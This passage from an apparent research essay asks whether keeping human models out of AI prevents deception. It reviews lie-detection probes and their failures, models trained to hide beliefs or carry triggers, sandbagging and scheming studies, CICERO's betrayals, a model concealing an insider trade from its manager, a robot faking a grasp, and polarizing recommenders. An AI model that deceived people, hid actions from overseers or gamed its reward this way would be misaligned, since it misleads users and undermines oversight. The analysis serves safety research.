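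One might try to settle the matter by measuring the mutual information between the system and humanity. If *X* stands for the facts about people and *S* for the system's internal state, the mutual information is

$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S)$$

where *H(X)* is our uncertainty about *X* and *H(X | S)* is what remains of it once we have inspected *S*. However, there is only one humanity. If we treat the facts about people as fixed, *H(X)* is zero, and so is the mutual information, even for a system that has memorized every psychology textbook. To get a useful answer, we would need a range of ways people might have been, with a probability for each, and we cannot repeat the training in worlds where people are different.

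Some facts about people also follow partly from physics. For example, how high a step a person can climb depends on gravity and leg length. A measure should therefore probably leave out whatever a system could work out from physics and other background knowledge. Garrabrant thought the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which he said nobody had invented yet.

Developers might not need a definition. Garrabrant mentioned a technique for stopping a credit-scoring system from using applicants' race, in which a second network tries to predict race from the first network's internal state, and training changes the first network until the predictions fail. This is harder with knowledge of people in general. Because race varies from one applicant to the next, the second network has to get it from the first. But facts about human nature stay the same, so the second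 network could learn them itself and answer correctly even if the first network contained no knowledge of them. If the developers gave it too little training to learn those facts, it might also fail to detect knowledge that the first network stored in an unfamiliar form.

### What interpretability research can tell apart so far

Several recent papers test whether interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, can detect lying. This bears on Garrabrant's pessimism about telling honest from manipulative thinking. Many of these papers use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to label its answers as honest or deceptive.

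In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested probes and other detectors on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One model acted on a hidden belief that the user was female. When asked to translate a sentence about buying a baguette into French, it used feminine word forms, and its written reasoning gave the user's sex as the reason. When a user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, it denied having any information. Another model gave uncritical praise to users who appeared to be researchers at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. In both cases the system conceals its model of the user from the user, which is close to what a transit panel would worry about.

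The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had told the models to lie. They scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to hide something. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on these models, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues also corrected a 2025 result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that their probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Fixing a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold lowered the figure to 73.2%.

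Probes may fail on new cases because they have learned to detect something other than deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes confused lying with negation, as in "The sky is not blue". According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe can be nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and worse than chance on other data.

Good examples for training and testing a detector are also hard to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers have too few cases they can confidently label as strategic deception. In one test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described its ramrod posture and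 professional calm, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A probe trained on answers like these might learn to detect fiction rather than deception.

Even with perfect labels, different deceptions might share no internal mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way, although no part of the program represents that tactic. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites evidence that a model can represent types of deception differently, though some of these representations overlap heavily.

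A more hopeful paper, *Telling FIBS* (2026), concludes that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. Some of its data come from models trained to answer questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar model that gives wrong answers to users named Alice, and think it is probably carrying out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything. Catching such a model would therefore be weak evidence that a probe could catch planned deception.

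So far these results support Garrabrant's view that honest and manipulative thinking are hard to tell apart, but not his view that trying to do so is hopeless. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but might be useful alongside other methods of checking. Shah's optimism depends only on that second use, since he expected overseers to combine several methods.

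A detector for thoughts about people should be easier to train than one for manipulation, because anyone can label a text as being about people or physics without knowing what the system believes or intends. The features for secretive and sycophantic behaviour that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 also show that researchers can locate some representations of people. But Garrabrant's proposal requires overseers to establish that a system has no such thoughts, and a search can miss some. A system might represent its overseers only as a process that sometimes interrupts its calculations, which a detector trained on ordinary descriptions of people could easily overlook.

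A simple alarm for thoughts about people would help little in the transit project, because the system has to think about riders all the time. The overseers would need to distinguish its thoughts about riders from its thoughts about the panel, whose members also ride trains. The alarm would work much better for a system that designs train brakes, because that system has little reason to think about what anyone believes.

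## Testing the claim that deception requires a model of the target's mind

A system that cannot model its overseers' minds seems unable to deceive them, and much of the case for keeping human models out of AI rests on this idea. Whether it is true depends partly on what counts as deception. Here, deception means causing a false belief in another to the deceiver's advantage. It is intentional if the deceiver aims at the false belief, as a con man does, and functional if it works without any intention or model of a mind, as when a harmless fly with a honeybee's stripes deceives birds.

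### Definitions that require an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Lewis on Friday, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis. If deceiving were just causing a false belief, Steffi would have deceived Paul, and a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive everyone who saw it. Some philosophers accept that people can deceive by accident, but many others, including Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul, reserve the word for deliberate cases.

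Carson's definition is slightly weaker than the traditional one, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. Suppose Michael doesn't know whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. The difference could matter for AI, since a system might argue for a design without representing whether the design is good.

To intend that someone should hold a false belief, one has to think of them as having beliefs, so both definitions of deception more or less require a psychological model. But the same trick can work without one. In an example from Kant, someone packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. If she expects the thief to conclude that the house will be empty, she deceives him. She might instead know only that burglaries in her street tend to follow the sight of luggage. Then she is not aiming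 at any belief, and on the traditional definition she has not deceived the thief, even if the trap catches him.

A transit panel that approves an unsafe tunnel is in the same position as the thief. The panel needs to know whether keeping models of humans out of the AI system would prevent its mistake, regardless of whether we call the process that led to it deception.

### Definitions from biology

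Intentions are little help in classifying insect behavior. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to attract mates, and eat the males that come. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) point out in *Deception* that this is clearly deception, although fireflies surely have no complex intentions or beliefs.

Biologists have therefore mostly defined deception by the deceiver's interests rather than its intentions. The definition used by William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, who study animal communication, requires the receiver to respond to a misleading signal in a way that benefits the signaller. It does not require the signaller to understand what it is doing or the receiver to lose anything.

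The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a more mathematical definition. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* depends on how much the signal changes that state's probability:

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. In Artiga and Paternotte's reconstruction of Skyrms, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and signallers systematically benefit from sending it while the receiver is harmed. Benefit and harm are both relative to what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state and acted in its own best interest.

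### A firefly that copies a mating signal

Some invented numbers show how such deception can last. Suppose a male *Photinus* sees the flash of a female of his own species. The signal is honest 90% of the time, and a predator sends it the other 10%. He gains 1 from a mate, loses 5 to a predator and gets 0 if he stays away. Approaching is therefore worth, on average,

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$$

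A male that approaches every such flash does better on average than one that ignores them all, so natural selection preserves the habit and the predators keep catching males. If *p* is the share of honest flashes, the average benefit of approaching is 6*p* − 5, which is positive as long as *p* is above 5/6, so the predators can send up to about one flash in six. If they send more than that, males that ignore the flash start to do better, and the trick stops working.

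*Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, describes a similar case with invented species. An area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest otherwise. If mates and predators both always flashed, a flash would come from a mate two times in three. With the payoffs used here, approaching a flash would be worth −1, so the deception would not last.

We can also apply Skyrms's measure. Suppose that before any flash there is a 45% chance that a female of the male's own species is nearby, a 5% chance that a predator is, and a 50% chance that neither is. After a flash, the chances are 90%, 10% and zero. If a predator sent the flash, it has doubled the probability of a mate who is not there, which is one bit of misinformation. The flash is therefore deceptive, because the predator gets a meal she would have missed if the male had known what she was,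 and he loses 5 when he could have stayed away.

An honest female's flash also carries misinformation on this measure, because it doubles the probability of a predator from 5% to 10%. It does not count as deceptive, because the male who approaches her does what he would have done if he had known the truth. Misinformation alone would therefore be far too broad a test, so the definition also uses benefits and harms to identify deceivers.

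Neither firefly has to model the other's mind. The predator's flash could have spread because females that produced it ate more and left more offspring. The predator does not need a behavioural model either, because she does not have to predict what any particular male will do.

### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte think benefits and costs are the wrong way to separate deception from error. People tell white lies that help the listener, and some participants in an experiment by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. Deception doesn't always involve a signal either. A stick insect that looks like a twig sends no message to the bird that overlooks it.

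Their alternative relies on what a trait is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. On their account, a trait or act is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming another creature and succeeds. The function can come from natural selection or from someone's intention, so the definition covers both fireflies and con men. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistakes a branch for a snake misinforms its group without deceiving it, since alarm calls exist because they have warned of real predators often enough.

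Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, later described deception as a kind of copying. The insect's shape has the function of making the bird represent a twig, as a real twig would, but the representation is false. This account still requires the bird to have a mind of some sort, since it must be able to represent a twig, but the insect doesn't have to represent anything.

A definition of deception based on function could apply to AI with little change. If training keeps certain outputs because they mislead people, then misleading people is part of their function, even if nothing in the system represents a person.

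### Definitions for AI systems

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. The definition does not require a system to have beliefs or goals. They ask whether we would call the behaviour deceptive if a person did it, which they think is what matters for reducing risk.

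This definition covers very different cases. One is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues also include digital organisms that played dead during a test designed to eliminate variants that reproduced too fast, and even language models that repeat common misconceptions, for example that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, the claim about knuckles is probably just an error. The model repeats it because people often write it, and would do so even if no reader had ever believed it.

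Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, suggest three signs that distinguish deception from mistakes. A false output is more likely to be deceptive if it becomes more common as it becomes more useful to the system, if it recurs in similar situations, and if experiments show that it changes people's beliefs and actions in ways that benefit the system. Developers can check for all three without deciding whether the system intends anything. But the survey's formal definition compares the receiver's belief with the system's belief, so it does not avoid questions about the system's mental states as completely as its authors hope.

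Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition for AI agents, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply to two small games. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if all of the following hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

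Belief and intention are defined here only by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose another policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

In the first game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S chooses whether to defend or retreat. T sees this choice and then decides whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. S scores 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

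S's best policy is always to defend, and T's best reply is to attack only if S retreats. A weak S then gets 2 for defending, but would get 1 for retreating and being attacked. T is right to leave defenders alone, because 90% of them are strong. But when S is weak, T has a false belief, since it acts as though S were strong and would have attacked if it had observed the truth. S also intends T's decision, because a weak S would prefer to retreat and get 3 if T were certain never to attack. S does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever its type. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T.

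S needs no model of T's mind to deceive T. Sahbane and colleagues trained S by having it repeatedly play randomly chosen policies against an opponent with a fixed policy, and S learned to deceive. The policy it learned is a single rule, "always defend", which contains no prediction about T.

When the researchers trained S as if it could not influence T's decision, S became honest in this game. In their second game, S could score only by influencing T's guess about a number that T could not see, so the same training taught S nothing useful. A different method, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects any that fails, produced honest and successful agents in both games. But that method needs a safe policy to start from, and the researchers could check every possible situation only because the games were tiny.

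The two AI definitions would classify a machine that worked like the firefly differently. If it always gave the same misleading signal and people systematically fell for it, Park and colleagues could count it as deceptive. Ward's definition would exclude the machine if it kept sending the signal even when this didn't affect anyone's decision, because it would then not intend to cause that decision. His definition therefore requires a system to respond to its effects on others, but not to represent their beliefs.

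### Animals and children

Among animals, deception that depends on what the target believes is hard to distinguish from a fixed routine or a learned habit. The harmless Western hog-nosed snake behaves like a venomous snake when a predator threatens it. If that fails, it plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. The snake could be following an inherited rule to play dead if the predator stays, even though the switch looks like a backup plan. Adjusting to the target's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that an animal has a model of the target's mind.

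Monkeys may be more flexible. Subordinate tufted capuchins sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and gives the caller more access to food. The caller might understand that the others will believe there is a predator, or it might just have learned that calling near food makes them leave, in which case it needs only a behavioural model.

The same uncertainty affects a famous case from Arnhem Zoo. The primatologist Frans de Waal reported in 1982 that a chimpanzee called Yeroen, after hurting his hand in a fight with a rival, Nikkie, limped only when Nikkie was around. Yeroen may have wanted Nikkie to believe that he was still injured. But he could also have noticed that Nikkie left him alone while he was really limping, and repeated the behaviour for that reason. One animal's behaviour after one fight is not enough to tell which explanation is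 right. Artiga and Paternotte mention the difficulty of recognizing intentions in primates as a reason to prefer a definition that covers both intentional and unintentional deception.

A better test would vary what the target knows and keep everything else the same. If Nikkie had just watched Yeroen walk normally, a limp would no longer fool him. Yeroen should then drop or change the act if he keeps track of Nikkie's beliefs, but limp as usual if he has only learned that limping prevents attacks. Even this test would not be conclusive, because Yeroen could have learned a rule about where Nikkie had been looking. But he would need more and more such rules to cope with new situations, and eventually the simpler explanation would be that he represents what Nikkie believes.

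Children learn to tell white lies between the ages of three and seven, according to research by Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee that Artiga and Paternotte cite. A first white lie may not require much understanding, since a girl who says she loves her grandmother's present may just be doing what her parents taught her. If she noticed her grandmother seeing her disappointed look and made up another reason for it, that would be better evidence of a psychological model. Children can also explain why they said something, which gives researchers evidence they cannot get from a chimpanzee, though a child may have learned the explanation from an adult too.

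### Similar disputes about AI "scheming"

Researchers face the same difficulty when they study whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many researchers took such moments as evidence of language.

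Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, had similarly been responding to his trainer's breathing.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and describes systems as though they had human thoughts, and that it rarely states what would count as evidence. One of Park and colleagues' main examples of strategic deception is the language model GPT-4 telling a TaskRabbit worker that it was a person with a vision impairment, so that he would solve a test designed to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed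 the web on the model's behalf, and that the prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had.

They also describe experiments on "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming, in which researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions and it did. This may only show that models follow instructions. To test whether a threatening story makes a difference, they suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers as much as it does over shutting itself down, its behavior in the shutdown case is weak evidence that it is trying to survive.

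Some evidence is harder to dismiss, such as an experiment in which a model managing an investment portfolio made a trade on an insider tip. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes decided to hide this from its manager and looked for an explanation that would not raise suspicion. Summerfield and colleagues would reply that the model may be playing a part, just as an actor can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone.

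If the model was role-playing, that is a good reason to doubt that it would deceive people outside the experiment, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can model them. An actor who improvises a convincing con man has to know how a victim thinks, even if he would never cheat anyone. The argument for withholding human models is about what a system could do if its motives turned out to be bad, so evidence from role-play is still relevant.

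Summerfield and colleagues ask for better experiments because they take the risk of AI systems scheming seriously. A useful experiment on what a deceptive system knows would resemble the one for Yeroen. Researchers could tell a model, in only some runs, that its manager has already seen the trading records, and check whether its account changes.

### Which forms of deception need which model

The table sorts forms of deception by the minimum a deceiver must know about the target. Many deceivers know more than that.

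| Least that the deceiver needs | Form of deception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | Looking like something else | A stick insect that birds take for a twig |
| Neither model | Sending a fixed false signal | A predatory firefly's copied flash |
| Neither model | Following a fixed routine with several steps | A harmless snake that threatens, then plays dead |
| Neither model | Following a rule that trial and error has found | The agent in the game that always defends |
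| Behavioural model | Timing a false signal by how others have responded before | A monkey that has learned that alarm calls clear a feeding site |
| Behavioural model | Choosing whichever presentation a particular audience has accepted before | A transit system that consults the panel's past decisions |
| Psychological model | Aiming at a false belief, as the traditional definition requires | A householder who packs a bag so that a thief will think the house is empty |
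| Psychological model | Fitting a new lie to what the target already knows or suspects | A trader who invents an excuse that is consistent with the records his manager has seen |
| Psychological model | Telling the truth to someone who expects a lie | Pavel, who is going to Pinsk, says so to distrustful Trofim, who concludes that he is going to Minsk |

Which of the last two kinds of knowledge a deceiver needs depends on how much experience he has. If Pavel had met Trofim a hundred times, he could have learned that Trofim always goes to the town Pavel did not name, without knowing why. At their first meeting he has no such record, so he has to work out what Trofim will think. A psychological model is therefore most useful to a deceiver who faces a new person or situation and has only one chance.

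The transit system may not be in that position if it sees the panel's decisions month after month. Withholding psychological models would make it much harder for the system to plan a lie for an unfamiliar panel. But the developers would also have to withhold the panel's decisions to stop the system from learning which presentations get bad designs approved.

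## Manipulation found by trial and error, without psychology

A system that knows nothing about people can still learn to mislead them if its developers keep adjusting it towards whatever people respond to. Trial-and-error optimization keeps whatever scores well, without a theory of why it works, so it can favor a misleading output just as natural selection favored the firefly's deceptive flash. If developers withhold human models, the remaining risk depends largely on how many attempts the optimization makes.

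### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The robot learns from a reward model fitted to these choices. If the reward model gives two clips total scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

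$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it.

The formula helps explain why more judgements of the same kind would not have corrected this. If people cannot tell a fake grasp from a real one, they will choose each about half the time, and the reward model will learn to give both the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier to learn, probably the fake one.

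The robot did not need to know that anyone was watching. Its movements were random at first, and some presumably happened to line up the hand with the object. Clips of these movements looked better than the others, so training made them more common.

The reward model is a behavioural model, so developers who withheld every model of humans would have to give it up. People could judge each attempt directly, and the robot would still learn the same fake, but training would take far longer. When the researchers taught another simulated robot to do a backflip, the reward model let it practise for about 70 hours while a person spent less than an hour making some 900 comparisons.

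### How many trials it takes

Suppose a shop tests two emails advertising the same coat. The honest one describes the coat, and 4% of its readers buy one. The other adds, falsely, that only three are left, and 5% buy. A program that knows nothing about scarcity or regret sends each email to *n* readers and keeps the one that sells more. The measured gap between the two rates varies by chance, and its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

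$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{n} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n}}$$

| Readers of each email | Expected sales, honest and false | Gap in standard errors | Chance that the false email sells more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 and 2.5 | 0.24 | 50% |
| 500 | 20 and 25 | 0.76 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 200 and 250 | 2.4 | 99% |
| 50,000 | 2,000 and 2,500 | 7.6 | Almost 100% |

If each email goes to 50,000 readers, the program will almost certainly choose the lie. If each goes to 50, the expected gap in sales is about a quarter of a standard error. The lie then sells more about 50% of the time, the honest email sells more about 31% of the time, and the two tie about 19% of the time.

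Even the smallest test therefore slightly favours the lie, and the evidence grows if the program pools its results. If a hundred shops each sent each email to 50 readers, together they would have the 5,000 readers per email in the third row. The program does not have to email the same reader twice, as long as readers respond in similar ways.

Stronger tricks take far fewer trials to detect. In the earlier illustration, knowing the transit panel's habits raised the pass rate of bad designs from 10% to 90%. If a certain style of chart had the same effect, five reviews with it and five without would usually reveal the difference. But the system would first have to find that style, and if only one presentation in a thousand worked so well, trying them at random would take about 1,000 reviews on average. A system that understood how the panel reads charts might think of it straight away.

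### Steering people's choices with a behavioural model

A human model can also take the place of trials on real people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained AI "adversaries" to steer people's choices in three simple games. Training them directly on people would have been too slow and required too many samples, so the researchers first trained a small neural network to predict what people did in ordinary versions of each game. The adversaries practised on this network and then played against new people recruited online.

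In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face when their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could not simply assign more to its target square. Even so, 157 players chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

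In simulated games, the adversary rewarded the target early on, until the player had settled on it, and then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. One simulated player tended to go back to the target after trying the other square without success. The adversary put the other square's rewards on the turns when the player went back, so the player never saw them.

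In the second game, players pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about how the player was doing, so it could not adapt to individual players. Its order had a small effect, leading 139 people to make 11.7 errors on average over 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

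The third game looks most like a con. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. We would say a person who did this had won the investor's trust and then betrayed it. The adversary had learned its strategy from a network that predicted how people's investments would respond to repayments.

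That network is a behavioural model, trained only to predict the player's next choice. Dezfouli and colleagues considered networks with at most ten recurrent units, the parts that carry information from one turn to the next. Nobody had to supply the network with a theory of trust or disappointment, though one might argue that some of its units track something like the player's belief about which square will give a reward.

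The researchers also tested how much a model of people in particular helped. They trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. Against the network that predicted human choices in the first game, this adversary got the target chosen 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that network. Withholding the behavioural model would therefore probably have made the steering much weaker. However, a company with millions of users could train an adversary on them instead.

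### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender is a program that chooses which articles, videos or products to show someone. Because it can make many recommendations to many people, it can easily run the trials that the coat shop needs. It can also affect what people will like later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable.

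The researchers built a toy news site in which seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The recommender was a small network that learned to predict the next click. In some runs they added population-based training, in which 20 recommenders learn at the same time and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. Over 20 matched pairs of runs, the added training made the predictions accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further.

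None of the recommenders learned by considering how its choices would affect later users. But a recommender that had made its users more predictable scored better, so it was more likely to be kept and copied. This is a small version of the outer-loop optimization that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. A company that repeatedly tests versions of its feed and keeps the most successful might produce the same effect. In the toy site, population-based training changed users more than training without it only when predictions were more than 60% accurate, and changed them less when accuracy was lower.

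Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that did learn from the long-term results of its choices. It showed each simulated user 30 political articles in sequence, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, a simplified version of an effect that some studies have found on social media. The recommender's only inputs were how many articles it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked.

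The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it first tried centrist and left-wing articles to identify what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which pushed them further left. For the second half of the session, it showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on users who were not part of its training.

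Suppose that showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, but raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by two percentage points. The recommender then gains 0.4 clicks from later articles if 20 remain, but only 0.1 if 5 remain. Polarizing the user therefore increases total clicks if done early in the session but reduces them if done near the end.

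Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not change preferences. The definition requires no intention and no model of anyone's mind. The gain from tampering can also be small. A simple comparison program that tried sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best, earned rewards similar to the recommender's. The recommender still learned the polarizing strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

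*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with a different model of how preferences change. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove a whole group of simulated users towards the same preferences, more so than a myopic one that considered only the next response.

All three papers used simulated users and assumed that recommendations change what people like. They are therefore good evidence that optimization exploits this effect when it exists, but poor evidence of how large the effect is on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The programs were also tiny by current standards, but that matters less, because polarizing users would still raise the same score for a more capable optimizer, which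 would probably find the strategy sooner.

### Which manipulation withholding would prevent

Withholding human models mainly prevents manipulation that a system has to plan because it has few chances to learn by trial and error. For example, if a panel reviews only a dozen of its transit designs a year, the system gets too few trials to find subtle tricks. If it also cannot predict how the panel will respond, it will probably find only tricks that have a very strong effect or that it often produces by chance.

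The same city might use an AI system to write notices for a ticketing app with a million users. If the developers score notices by sales, the system could learn within a day that "last seats at this price" sells tickets, whether or not the claim is true. Keeping psychology books out of its training data would do little to prevent this.

In intermediate cases, it matters whether the system can learn from trials elsewhere. A thousand cities might each have a panel that meets once a month to review one design. If one company supplies all of them and trains its system on their combined decisions, the system has 12,000 decisions a year to learn from, although each panel makes only 12. A behavioural model fitted to old decisions would provide even more trials, because the system could test new presentations on it. The developers would therefore have to withhold the decisions of similar panels as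 well as the panel's own.

People also have the least chance to notice a pattern in rare situations. The shop's customers might eventually stop believing that only three coats are left, and its rivals or a regulator might complain, but a panel that approves one tunnel has no such history to learn from. Preventing planned manipulation is therefore valuable, even though it doesn't stop the more common kind.

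### Remedies for the rest

If trial and error finds manipulation through people's responses, the obvious remedy is to change which responses count or what people see before they respond. But fixing one trick at a time will miss any that people have not noticed. For the robot hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This solved that particular problem, but only after someone had noticed the fake grasp.

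More frequent feedback helps with a different fault. Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected judgements only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game *Pong*, this sometimes produced a program that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on and on. People can correct such behaviour if they give judgements throughout training, but only if they can see that something is wrong, and a person who approved a fake grasp once would probably approve it again.

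The shop could choose a better score, such as sales minus returns. The false message would then score lower if customers discovered the lie and returned their coats. But most customers would never find out how many coats the shop had, so the new score would favour lies that customers do not detect, which are arguably worse.

Developers can also prevent a system from learning about the long-term effects of its outputs. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a recommender with several parts. The part that serves users' interests would not use reinforcement learning, though parts that serve others, such as content creators, could. This removes the reward for preparing users for later recommendations. But Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender also shifted preferences, and Krueger and colleagues showed that myopia is harder to achieve than it looks.

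Their test was a simple game in which a program that cooperated lost half a point immediately but gained a full point in the next round. A program that considers only the current round should never cooperate. Ordinary myopic programs passed, but those that also underwent population-based training often learned to cooperate, because selection favoured programs with better results over time. Even without that selection, Q-learning failed in three of five runs. The researchers then moved programs between copies of the game, so that the later gain from cooperating went to whichever program came next. This "context swapping" largely restored myopic behaviour in the game, but it did not work well in the toy news site.

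Other remedies require the knowledge that developers wanted to withhold. Carroll and colleagues propose to penalize a recommender for moving preferences away from a trusted comparison. In simplified notation, their measure is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\,[\,x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,]$$

Here *x* is the item the user chooses at step *t*, *u* is the user's preferences under the recommender, and *u* labelled "safe" is what those preferences would have been under the comparison. Each product is how much the user values the item. If an angry political video is worth 0.9 to a user after a month of recommendations, but would otherwise have been worth 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the total. On this measure, the recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse than the myopic one, and the myopic one did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty.

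To calculate the penalty, developers need a model that predicts how each user's preferences will develop, and that model could also be used to manipulate users. They also have to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest, among other options, comparing them with the changes that would occur if recommendations were random. A good recommender might then be penalized for introducing a listener to jazz, even if the listener is glad of it.

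Systems can also mislead people when nobody's response affects the score. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) describes a simulated robot cooking in a kitchen with a wet floor. The quickest route would knock over the warning sign, and a person who came in later would assume the floor was dry and slip. The robot took the longer route only when its reward included an estimate of how well the person would do afterwards, given what that person could see. An estimate that assumed the person could see everything did not help, because such a person would not need the sign. A robot with no model of what people can see would therefore have knocked the sign over. Klassen and colleagues consider it an open challenge to include people's beliefs more explicitly.

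Some remedies need no human model inside the system. The shop could limit each test to 50 readers, which would make small advantages hard to find, including the advantage of a clear description of the coat over a vague one. Or it could have an employee check every message before the program tries it and reject the false ones. That would work against the invented shortage, since the employee can count the coats. It would work less well against "only three left in the shop" when that is true but a delivery of 500 is due that evening.

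## How much knowledge of a person adds to an AI's persuasive power

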